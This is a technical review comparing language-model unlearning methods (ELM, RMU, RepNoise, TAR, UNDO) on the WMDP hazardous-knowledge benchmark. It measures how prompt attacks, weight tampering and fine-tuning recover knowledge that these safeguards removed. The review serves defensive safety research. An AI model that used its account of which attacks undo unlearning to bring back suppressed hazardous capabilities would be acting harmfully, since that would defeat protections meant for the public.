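On Zephyr-7B, the three methods scored about the same on biology. The test has 1,273 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than the 0.8-point gap between ELM and RMU. RMU kept slightly more general knowledge than ELM. RepNoise did worse on the other measures, leaving much of the cybersecurity knowledge in place and lowering the MMLU score by 5.2 points. Linear probes recovered almost nothing about the right answers from the activations of the ELM and RMU models, but they still recovered some answers from the RepNoise model, especially in cybersecurity.

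ELM's clear advantage on Zephyr-7B is fluency, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest a reason. On forget-set text, both ELM and RMU make the size of the model's activations abnormal in the early layers. The activations return to normal by the middle layers in the ELM model but stay abnormal to the end in the RMU model, which probably makes its output less fluent.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fluency result reverses, and ELM's reverse perplexity is more than twice RMU's. But that RMU model still answered 46% of the biology questions correctly, so it could write an ordinary answer to many of them. Reverse perplexity compares two methods fairly only if they have removed about the same amount of knowledge. Even then, a lower value is not always better, since all three unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B wrote more predictable text than the original.

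ELM caused much more forgetting than the other methods on both Llama models. On Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was developed, ELM lowered the biology score to 28.7%, compared with 33.5% for RMU and 35.3% for RepNoise. RMU also badly damaged Mistral-7B, lowering its MMLU score from 59.7% to 27.1%.

### How much of the lead comes from tuning

ELM beats RMU only on the models where Gandikota and colleagues tuned RMU themselves. On Zephyr-7B, where they downloaded the model that RMU's developers had released, the two methods tie.

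The RMU search for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B covered 18 combinations of retain weight, layers and learning rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the settings chosen for Llama-3-8B, without a separate search. Every run used 6.5 for c, the length of RMU's random target vector, which is the value that suits Zephyr-7B. This is a serious restriction because the target has to be large relative to the activations it replaces, and the size of those activations differs between models and layers.

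Three other groups have trained RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all of them lowered the model's biology score to between 26% and 28%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che and colleagues used c = 20 and a much smaller retain weight. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues searched values of c from 5 to 500. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues took many of their settings from Che's group and report a biology score of 27% and an MMLU score of 60%.

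| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU, biology | RMU, MMLU | ELM, biology | ELM, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 46.2% | 56.5% | 32.2% | 61.6% |
| Che and colleagues | 26% | 59% | 24% | 59% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27.8% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 60.9% |

Poor tuning of RMU therefore probably explains most or all of ELM's 14-point lead on this model. Poor tuning also seems to explain ELM's lead over RepNoise. Gandikota and colleagues trained RepNoise through a low-rank adapter, although the original method changes all the weights, and its biology score was still 59.9% after they tried 60 combinations of settings. Che's group trained all the weights and lowered the biology score to 29%, with MMLU at 59%.

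ELM's results also worsen just as much when someone else tunes it. Zhu and colleagues lowered its biology score only to 56.7%, which would make RMU look far better. They searched nine combinations of loss weights for ELM and 18 settings for RMU, and kept ELM's learning rate at a quarter of the value Che's group used. They also chose models by a measure that gives equal weight to forgetting and general ability, which may have favoured mild settings. Any of these choices could explain why ELM erased so little.

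The ranking also changes with the model and the forget set. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zhu's group found that RMU and ELM produced similar forgetting (30.9% and 32.3%), but ELM lowered the MMLU score more. When they replaced the scientific papers in the forget set with textbook passages written by a language model, ELM erased slightly more than RMU from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (45.0% against 49.2%) but also lowered its MMLU score more.

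Neither method is consistently better at preserving knowledge close to the target, either. After Zhu's group removed hazardous biology knowledge from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model's score on MMLU's college biology questions fell from 72.9% to 60.4% with RMU and to 46.3% with ELM. But when the target was cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model scored higher on computer security questions with ELM (37.0%) than with RMU (25.0%).

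A test on the Harry Potter books follows the same pattern. Gandikota and colleagues lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on questions about the books from 66.4% to 38.3% with ELM, but only to 51.0% with RMU. They cautioned that RMU might need a more thorough search. Zhu's group used a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and textbook passages about the books. Their scores were 25.4% with RMU and 36.0% with ELM.

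### A random vector in place of ELM's target

ELM and RMU differ in many ways, including the loss, the trained weights and the settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the target. Gandikota and colleagues came closer in a test on Zephyr-7B. They kept ELM's training but replaced the novice-like target in the erase loss with a random vector. In a further version, they also replaced the text for the fluency loss with random Wikipedia text.

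| Erase target | Text for the fluency loss | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| ELM's target | ELM's text | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Random vector | ELM's text | 57.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% |
| Random vector | Random text | 51.3% | 30.6% | 58.4% |
| No erase loss | ELM's text | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% |

The content of the target made a large difference in biology but hardly any in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the random target removed 15.6 points of accuracy, or 91% of the 17.1 that ELM's target removed, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. In biology, the random target removed only 6.5 points, or 19% of the 34.7 that ELM's removed.

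On its own, the cybersecurity result would suggest that noise works as well as a principled target, while the biology result would suggest that it barely works. The other parts of ELM can't explain the fall in the cybersecurity score. The score stayed at 42.7% without the erase loss, and it still fell to 30.6% when the fluency loss also used random text.

Biology may be harder to erase than cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B started 39 points above guessing in biology and 19 in cybersecurity, and even ELM took longer to lower the biology score. Longer or stronger training with the random target might have lowered it too. The random version still scored 1.2 points higher than ELM on MMLU, so there was some room to train it harder before it was as damaged as ELM.

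The description "random vector" also doesn't specify whether the model was trained on one fixed vector or a new one for each token. A fixed vector would teach the model to favour the same meaningless words every time, whereas new vectors would amount to a nearly uniform target, so one kind of noise might work better than the other.

Fluency, measured by reverse perplexity, was about the same with both targets (around 11). The published sample answers differ, but there is only one for each version. ELM answered a question about vaccine development in readable sentences that drift off topic, while the version with a random target gave a broken fragment.

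The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with RMU that a novice-like target can improve forgetting, at least in biology. It provides no evidence about removal, because the relearning results cover only the full method.

### ELM's own relearning test

Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on the original forget set. Its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, and its cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%. The recovery fractions are

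biology: (42.2 − 29.7) / (64.4 − 29.7) = 36%

cybersecurity: (29.4 − 27.2) / (44.3 − 27.2) = 13%

"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" concludes that fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back, but that this is harder. However, it reports the test only for ELM, not for RMU, RepNoise or the version with a random target. Such a mild attack might have recovered just as little knowledge from the others.

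### Eight methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology texts, and attacked each resulting model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

The list includes ELM, RMU, RepNoise and gradient difference, but not plain weight noise. It also includes a version of RMU trained against simulated attacks on the activations, and circuit breaking, which pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. PB&J, a method by one of the co-authors, removes parts of the activations that matter for the forget set but matter little for other text. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against a simulated adversary who briefly fine-tunes it, so that the adversary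 gains little.

Che's group saved eight versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and utility. Their measure of that balance is

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in utility) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

Utility is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, count for a quarter each. A score of 1 means that the model guesses on WMDP and has lost no utility. Before any attack, ELM lost 0.46 in WMDP accuracy and about 0.03 in utility, for a score of (0.46 − 0.03) / 0.45, or 0.95. Only circuit breaking scored higher, at 0.96. RMU scored 0.84 and RepNoise 0.78.

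The table shows what the attacks changed. The recovery fractions are calculated from the rounded scores and are for the most effective tampering attack on each model.

| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 7.8 | 70% | 75% | 71% | |
| ELM | 59% | 7.6 | 24% | 38% | 71% | about 100% |
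| RMU | 59% | 6.8 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with simulated attacks | 60% | 7.1 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 59% | 7.1 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| Gradient difference | 52% | 1.3 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| Circuit breaking | 61% | 7.6 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| PB&J | 63% | 7.8 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |
| TAR | 54% | 1.2 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

ELM lost its entire advantage after tampering. Its biology score rose back to 71%, the same as the tampered original model's, so the knowledge had remained in the model. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning on text from outside the forget set raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step on such text could not have taught the model so much hazardous biology.

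ELM, RMU and RepNoise are easier to compare because all three scored 59% on MMLU. The attacks recovered less knowledge from RMU and RepNoise, which both randomise activations, than from ELM. However, RMU lost a full point on MT-Bench while ELM lost only 0.2, so some of RMU's resistance could come from general damage to the model. The benchmark had no noise control that could reveal this.

Recovery after RMU can also exceed 70%, since fine-tuning on school mathematics restored 92% of the lost biology accuracy in another RMU version of this model. RMU seems to have slowed these particular attacks without removing much more knowledge than ELM.

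The benchmark is not fully independent, because its co-authors include Rohit Gandikota, who led the ELM paper, and Domenic Rosati, who led the RepNoise paper, but none of RMU's developers. Gandikota's involvement makes ELM's result more convincing, since he knew the method best. ELM's low score before the attacks also rules out poor tuning, which spoiled the comparison by Zhu's group.

### Prompt attacks

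ELM's score rose by 14 points under the best prompt attack, more than that of any other method. Some of that rise may not come from undoing the unlearning, because the best prompt also raised the original model's score by 5 points. But ELM was also weak against prompts in the other studies. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, recovered much of ELM's lost accuracy by changing only the prompt, while RMU and TAR held up. Fan and colleagues found that ELM had almost no resistance to an automated search for hostile prompts, and that the search hardly affected IDK+AP, which trains the model to answer "I don't know".

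Gandikota and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. Their search for hostile prompts failed against ELM even after more than 5,000 steps, but succeeded against the original model within 200. They tried to make the model answer an open question and judged the text it produced, whereas the later studies measured how often it chose the right multiple-choice option. Both results can be true, because a model may pick out a correct answer and still fail or refuse to write it out.

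The tampering results may still help a company that keeps its weights private judge its risk from prompt attacks. Che's group tested 65 models, 64 that it had trained and one released by TAR's developers. On all but one, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied a secret prompt attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer who finds that fine-tuning recovers little can therefore be more confident that prompts will too. High recovery by fine-tuning is weaker evidence that prompts will succeed, since circuit breaking and RepNoise withstood the prompts but not the tampering.

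The attacks' success on WMDP did not carry over well to other tests of dangerous biology. WMDP scores correlate moderately (r = 0.64) with scores on the institute's own biology evaluation, but how much tampering raised a model's WMDP score poorly predicted how the model did on that evaluation. A recovery fraction of 100% therefore means that multiple-choice accuracy has fully recovered, and it may overstate how much practical ability has returned.

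### Why ELM's two relearning results differ

ELM's recovery fraction in biology was 36% in its developers' test and about 100% in the benchmark by Che and colleagues. The developers used Zephyr-7B and an adapter of much lower rank than the one Che's group trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ELM may remove more knowledge from Zephyr-7B, or the smaller adapter may be harder to undo.

The strength of the attack is a more likely explanation. The developers reported the result of one fine-tuning attack, whereas Che's group reported the worst outcome from several. Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the learning rate, the amount of text and the number of steps. For example, NPO looked fairly resistant to one pass through 20 samples but not to one pass through 60.

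Taking the worst of several outcomes biases the result upward, because chance raises some scores. The standard errors are little more than a point, so this bias can explain only a small part of ELM's 47-point rise. The worst case is also the right measure for models whose weights are public.

A weak attack gives only a lower bound on how much knowledge remains in the weights. The 42.2% in the developers' test shows that at least a third of the lost accuracy was recoverable from Zephyr-7B, and all of it may have been. The 70% for RMU and 88% for RepNoise are also lower bounds, because even the benchmark's attacks were short. The text gives a maximum of 16 fine-tuning steps, though the list of settings includes runs of 50, and a determined adversary could run thousands.

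### TAR's resistance and its cost

TAR was the only method that kept most of the knowledge from coming back. The best tampering attack raised its biology score from 28% to 36%, a recovery fraction of 19%. The paper's text mentions a fine-tuning attack that gained more than 10 points, which does not quite match the 8-point gain in the table. But TAR's MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, and the model often could not write fluent text. Its unlearning score was 0.09, the lowest of all eight methods, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

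TAR's simulated attacks during training probably helped it resist relearning, beyond any effect of the damage to the model. Gradient difference damaged the model about as much as TAR did, with an MT-Bench score of 1.3 and an MMLU score of 52%, yet its biology score went back up to 67%. A collapse in conversational ability is therefore not enough to stop relearning.

The two models could still be broken in different ways. TAR may have made the weights hard to fine-tune for any purpose, so that teaching the model a harmless new subject would also be difficult. Either way, nobody could use this version of TAR in a product. Its result also isn't evidence for using noise or a novice-like target, because TAR's distinctive feature is training against an attacker.

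### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice scores can miss both knowledge that a model reveals in free text and a model's inability to write. Fan and colleagues therefore asked unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer WMDP's biology questions in their own words. They showed each model two examples of the desired format, and a separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. Their benchmark covers twelve methods, including ELM, RMU and TAR but not RepNoise.

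| Method | Free-text answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| ELM | 38% |
| RMU | 16% |
| Circuit breaking | 18% |
| Gradient difference | 3% |
| NPO | 2% |
| TAR | 0% |

ELM left more than twice as many correct answers as RMU. Two other judges, a larger model of the same kind and a general-purpose chat model, gave lower or similar scores but ranked the methods in the same order. The sampling errors were two or three points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

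Gradient difference and NPO scored near zero, but they often produce malformed text, so their scores overstate how well they work. RMU had the best balance between forgetting and utility in this benchmark. Its free-text answers can also be nonsense, but it kept much more of the model's ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems.

ELM may have had too little training here. Fan's group ran every method for 125 steps of four texts each, with learning rates at most a quarter of the rate Che's group used for ELM. Fan's group also classed ELM with methods that train a model to refuse, so they trained it on a forget set rewritten as questions and answers, whereas ELM's developers used passages of text. The 38% shows that this version of ELM left a lot of knowledge that was easy to recover, but a better-tuned version might not.

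After 100 steps of relearning on the forget set, methods that reverse the gradient generally kept more of their effect than RMU, circuit breaking or ELM. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with only NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Relearning raised biology accuracy from 36% to 69% with NPO and from 32% to 79% with RMU.

Fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks had the opposite result, raising the NPO model's score to between 53% and 70% but leaving the RMU model's between 32% and 36%. One of those tasks used the same school mathematics problems that had reversed RMU's effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so RMU's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning seems to depend on the model or the settings.

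Storing the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with fewer bits, which people do to run a model on cheaper hardware, recovered none of the lost performance on WMDP with either method. On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO resisted relearning somewhat better than RMU, but the NPO model solved none of the mathematics problems, while the RMU model solved 90% of them.

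## Why a perfect output target can leave the knowledge in place

Fine-tuning restored essentially all the biology accuracy that ELM had removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One possible reason is that ELM's target imitates ignorance poorly, because it comes from the model's own prediction of how a novice would write. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better target would help. They used the best one possible, the outputs of an oracle model that had never learned the subject.

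### Copying a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues trained their own small models, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. In the language experiment, the knowledge to remove was Korean. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and an oracle with the same architecture on only the English.

The arithmetic experiment used models with 300 million parameters. The reference model trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with ordinary English text. The oracle received more English in place of the multiplication and division.

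They then trained each reference model to copy its oracle by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher". At each position in a text, the loss is

KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) = Σ p_teacher(x) × log( p_teacher(x) / p_student(x) )

The loss sums over every token x in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. The texts included Korean, so the reference model learned to predict Korean as badly as the oracle did. For comparison, a second student started from random weights and learned from the same teacher on the same texts.

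Both students learned to match the oracle almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the two students and the oracle for 500 steps on the knowledge they were supposed to lack, using about eight million tokens of Korean or two million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and, at each check, used the result from the rate that had worked best for the attacker. This attack is much longer than any in the benchmark by Che and colleagues.

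The former reference model relearned quickly. The oracle and the student that had started from random weights both relearned slowly, at about the same rate. The three models had behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference must come from what was already in their weights. The oracle is an essential comparison because an attack this long also teaches new material. Even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy in arithmetic.

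### How equal outputs can hide different weights

A hypothetical model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is a × b, where b stores some knowledge and a controls how much of it reaches the output. Model A has learned the subject and has b = 2, while model B has learned almost nothing and has b = 0.1. If a = 0 in both, both outputs are zero, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the models.

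An attacker fine-tunes both models towards an output of 1, with the loss ½(ab − 1)². The gradient with respect to a is −b at the start, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a to 0.2 in model A and to 0.01 in model B. The outputs become 0.4 and 0.001. Model A gets much further because fine-tuning only has to reconnect knowledge that the model already stores.

Training towards an output of zero would never have fixed this, because once a reaches zero, the gradient with respect to b is also zero and b stays where it is. Similarly, when a model already matches its oracle, further training to match it doesn't change the weights that store Korean.

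### What this implies for ELM

Lee and colleagues did not test ELM, so applying their result to it is an inference. Like the loss in the oracle experiment, all three of ELM's losses depend only on the model's predictions. The oracle experiment used a much better target, made a full pass through the pretraining texts and let every weight change. ELM uses an approximate target and a few thousand short texts, and in Zephyr-7B it trains only a tiny adapter. If matching a real oracle leaves the knowledge in the weights, matching ELM's approximate target probably does too. This would explain why fine-tuning could undo ELM so completely.

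The same argument applies to gradient difference, NPO and entropy maximisation, which also define their goal by the model's outputs. It applies less directly to RMU, whose target is an activation.

There are two reasons for caution. Korean and multiplication are broad skills, whereas many WMDP questions test separate facts, which a model might store differently. ELM's target, as printed, also makes an expert's words less likely than a novice would, which could disturb the weights more than matching an oracle does. But gradient ascent overshoots the novice even further, and relearning can reverse that too.

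*RULER* (2026) describes a similar gap in small networks trained on tables of records. It tested five unlearning methods, including one that trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised teacher on the forget set. The results suggest that these methods are designed to change the outputs but don't constrain the activations in the middle layers.

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026), a recent method related to ELM, may have the same weakness. It instructs a model to respond as if it never knew a subject, then trains a student model to behave that way without the instruction by matching the prompted model's logits for the most likely tokens. Those tokens mostly begin a refusal or an expression of uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues report that the trained model resists prompts designed to reverse the unlearning. However, the student starts from the original weights, so the oracle experiment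 suggests that fine-tuning could still bring the knowledge back.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Unlearn-and-distill trains a new network because the old weights may still hold the hazardous knowledge. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a randomly initialised network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The developer can use the original pretraining data for distillation without labelling which parts are hazardous.

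Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU as the first step. The distilled models always relearned more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle.

The unlearning step before distillation still mattered, because the student learns whatever remains in the teacher's outputs. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80%. With RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%. The student distilled from the RMU model relearned faster than the other students, though much more slowly than the RMU model itself.

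Accuracy can understate how much a teacher passes on to its student. If a teacher answers 41 to "6 × 7" but gives 42 a probability of 0.3, the student still learns that 42 is a good candidate. A uniform output contains no such hint. In the language experiment, entropy maximisation raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. At its lowest learning rate, RMU raised the English loss more, to 5.46, and the Korean loss less, to 7.27.

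A uniform distribution poorly describes how an ignorant person writes, but it worked well as a first step because it hid the knowledge thoroughly and did little other damage. Lee and colleagues did not try ELM. RMU's poor result may also be partly due to tuning, since they chose its layers and the length of its random vector by hand and then searched only over learning rates.

In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers doubted that RMU is better than simpler methods. It might only appear better on WMDP because the benchmark's forget and retain texts differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are. A method can reduce its training loss by reacting to those other differences and then fail on the benchmark's questions. If the texts differed mainly in how hazardous they are, RMU's advantage might disappear. A critic in the same discussion was surprised by RMU's weaker result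 in arithmetic and would have guessed that it would beat the other methods there.

The critic also suspected that RMU changes little besides the predictions on hazardous text. If so, distilling from an RMU model would be much the same as removing the hazardous texts and distilling from the original model. The researcher thought that small changes in the predictions on harmless text could matter too, but nobody had run the experiment.

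In preliminary tests by the same group, removing the forget texts from the distillation data worked when the subjects were Korean and English. It failed with simple children's stories, where the student still performed well on the excluded material, apparently because the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories contained enough information about it. Unlearning the teacher first did not always solve the problem. In one case, the researchers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into another small model, which was still vulnerable to relearning. Hazardous virology is much closer to ordinary biology than Korean is to English, so similar failures could occur on WMDP.

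### UNDO: damage and repair

Training a fresh network takes a lot of computing. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer unlearns the knowledge, damages every weight in the copy, and then repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged unlearned model. The damage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

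Here θ is a weight of the unlearned model and N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight disappears, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the result is a freshly initialised network.

For a weight of 0.5, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2, this gives

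0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212

Shrinking takes away 0.3 and the noise adds 0.012, so most of the change comes from shrinking. Lee and colleagues used these values of α and β when they compared UNDO with other methods on language and arithmetic.

They also varied α and β in the language experiment. Raising α made the model more resistant to relearning, while β had much less effect. Full-strength noise helped when α was only 0.1, but at most other values of α, less noise worked about as well or better. They conclude that shrinking alone, with β = 0, can also be effective, and they used it for their WMDP experiments.

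Shrinking alone cannot remove information, because anyone who knew α could divide every weight by 1 − α and recover the unlearned model exactly. If shrinking and repair together remove the knowledge, the removal must happen during the repair. A plausible explanation is that distillation rebuilds what the teacher's outputs require and puts little pressure on the model to rebuild a capability that those outputs do not show.

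UNDO is therefore weak evidence that noise works as an unlearning method, despite its name. The random numbers contribute little, and the method depends on a repair step that simply adding noise to the weights does not include.

### How much robustness costs

To compare values of α, Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from unlearning alone to retraining on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

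P is each model's performance on the forbidden task after the attack. Suppose accuracy after the attack is 90% for the unlearned model, 50% for the filtered one and 60% for UNDO. UNDO's robustness is then (60 − 90) / (50 − 90), or 75%. The filtered model's score counts as 100% robustness because even a model that never saw the material can learn it during the attack.

They started with models unlearned by entropy maximisation, set β to 0.1 and tried values of α up to 0.8. Distillation continued until the damaged model regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained task, or until it had seen all the pretraining data once. In the language experiment, robustness grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. In the arithmetic experiment, robustness improved little until α reached about 0.55.

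At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would take and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The reduced labeling may matter more, because filtering requires someone to classify the whole pretraining set, while UNDO needs labels only for the small forget and retain sets in its first step.

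The method still requires a lot of computing by the standards of unlearning. In the language experiment, entropy maximisation took 100 training steps, while repairing a model damaged at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. The repair took about 20% in arithmetic. The critic in the online discussion pointed out that even 50% robustness required about 30% of the computing needed to train from scratch, and had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%.

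The researchers replied that companies may have faster ways to distil. Their own distillation was surprisingly slow, perhaps because of a setting in the loss or because they had trained the original models too briefly for a fair comparison. They agreed with the critic that damaging only the weights most involved in the unwanted capability might take less compute. That would resemble the Fisher-scaled noise in earlier work on images.

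A company that already distils large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run would avoid most of the cost, because it could apply unlearning to the large model first and then distil as usual.

### Comparison with RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with RepNoise, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and several methods not designed to resist relearning. They also included UNDIAL, which unlearns by distillation but does not damage the weights. They tested each model against attacks of 40 and 500 steps.

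RepNoise and SAM both weakened considerably under the stronger attack. In both language and arithmetic, UNDO had a better trade-off between preserving the desired skill and resisting relearning than any of the other methods. Its results were also close to those of retraining on filtered data.

RepNoise, SAM and UNDO all built on entropy maximisation, which made the comparison fair in one respect. Lee and colleagues also tried eight settings each for RepNoise and SAM. But UNDO used far more computing, and the other methods might have resisted relearning better with longer training.

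The oracle experiment makes it less likely that extra training alone explains UNDO's advantage. In that experiment, the reference model also went through long distillation from a perfect teacher, without any damage to its weights, and it still relearned quickly.

### The weaker results on WMDP

For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The benchmark's texts had caused problems, especially in biology and for methods other than RMU, so they had another language model turn the texts into questions and answers. They unlearned the material with entropy maximisation or RMU, shrank the weights with α = 0.25 and no noise, and repaired the model by distillation.

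UNDO made relearning slower for both first-step methods, in biology and in cybersecurity. The attacks varied in the texts, their length and the learning rate, and some shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to attacks that shrank the weights first than to the others, so testing fewer attacks could have made it look safer than it was.

But the repair was incomplete, and stronger damage made this much worse:

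| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked so well in language and arithmetic, the repaired model did no better than guessing. At α = 0.25, UNDO lowered MMLU by about 5 points on average. UNDO made existing methods more robust on WMDP, but other methods achieved a similar balance between MMLU and resistance to relearning.

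Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on. If a repair at α = 0.6 needed 20–35% of the original data, as it did in the small models, it would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. They expect companies with more computing power and the original data to do better. This is plausible, but the WMDP experiment cannot confirm it.

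### Whether fresh weights block hidden knowledge

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay by UNDO's first author, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that robust unlearning after training is probably impossible without a lot of compute, because networks do not store capabilities in separate parts. On this view, removing a capability requires enough damage to the weights, but the developer must also repair the model and test whether the capability returns. The failures of existing methods support this view but do not prove that every method would need that much compute.

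The essay uses subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it, to explain why fresh weights work. According to the theory, as summarised in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), this happens when the student starts close enough to the teacher. If transfer requires a shared starting point, a randomly initialised student should not pick up anything hidden in the teacher.

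Experimental results from 2026 conflict on whether a student model must share its teacher's starting point for transfer to occur. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found in controlled tests that a shared starting point was strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without one. They gave small language models, the teachers, a preference for an animal, then trained student models on number sequences the teachers generated. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group. When the two differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did.

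The effect was also much smaller with different models. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in probability was 35.3 points with the same model and 0.8 points with different ones. Fresh weights therefore seem to weaken this kind of transfer greatly without always preventing it. The remaining transfer is a bigger problem for the essay's explanation than for the unlearning results, because Lee and colleagues directly tested how fast their distilled models relearned.

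UNDO has a higher risk of passing on hidden knowledge than distillation into a fresh network, because its student is a damaged copy of its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a skill can pass between models that share a base. They taught a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a copy of the original language model on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text with no digits. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student learned from the teacher's chosen words instead of its probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variation.

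UNDO also distils from probabilities. The teacher in that experiment had the skill and could use it openly, but UNDO's teacher has already been through unlearning, and UNDO's student starts from weakened weights. Whether hazardous knowledge can still pass to the student through these probabilities is an open question. A low value of α could make this easier because it leaves more of the teacher's weights in the student.

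## What a stronger test would require

Lee and colleagues could tell whether knowledge was hidden or missing because they attacked an oracle model alongside the unlearned ones. No published study appears to have done this for ELM and noise on WMDP, or compared the two at equal utility. Researchers have already released most of the models and questions such an experiment would need.

### Noise controls with the same loss of utility

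*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent brought the WMDP scores of Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B close to 25%, but also cut their MMLU scores substantially. A method that combines entropy maximisation with ordinary training on the retain set did the same.

Damage can also make a model look robust, as it may have done with TAR, but it does not always do so. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after fine-tuning. The only way to find out how much of a model's resistance comes from damage is to attack other, equally damaged models as controls, and ELM needs four of these.

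| Control | How to build it | What it would show if ELM did better |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in all weights | Add random numbers to every weight | ELM does more than general damage |
| Noise where ELM acts | Add a random low-rank matrix to each weight matrix that ELM changes | The gain does not come only from confining the change to a few early layers |
| Random change of the same size | Replace each of ELM's corrections with a random one of equal rank and length | The direction of ELM's change matters |
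| Random output target | Keep ELM's training but replace its target | The novice-like target matters |

The researcher would increase the noise in the two noise controls at the top of the table until each model's utility had fallen as far as the ELM model's. Loss on ordinary text is a better measure of that fall than a benchmark score, because it changes smoothly with the noise.

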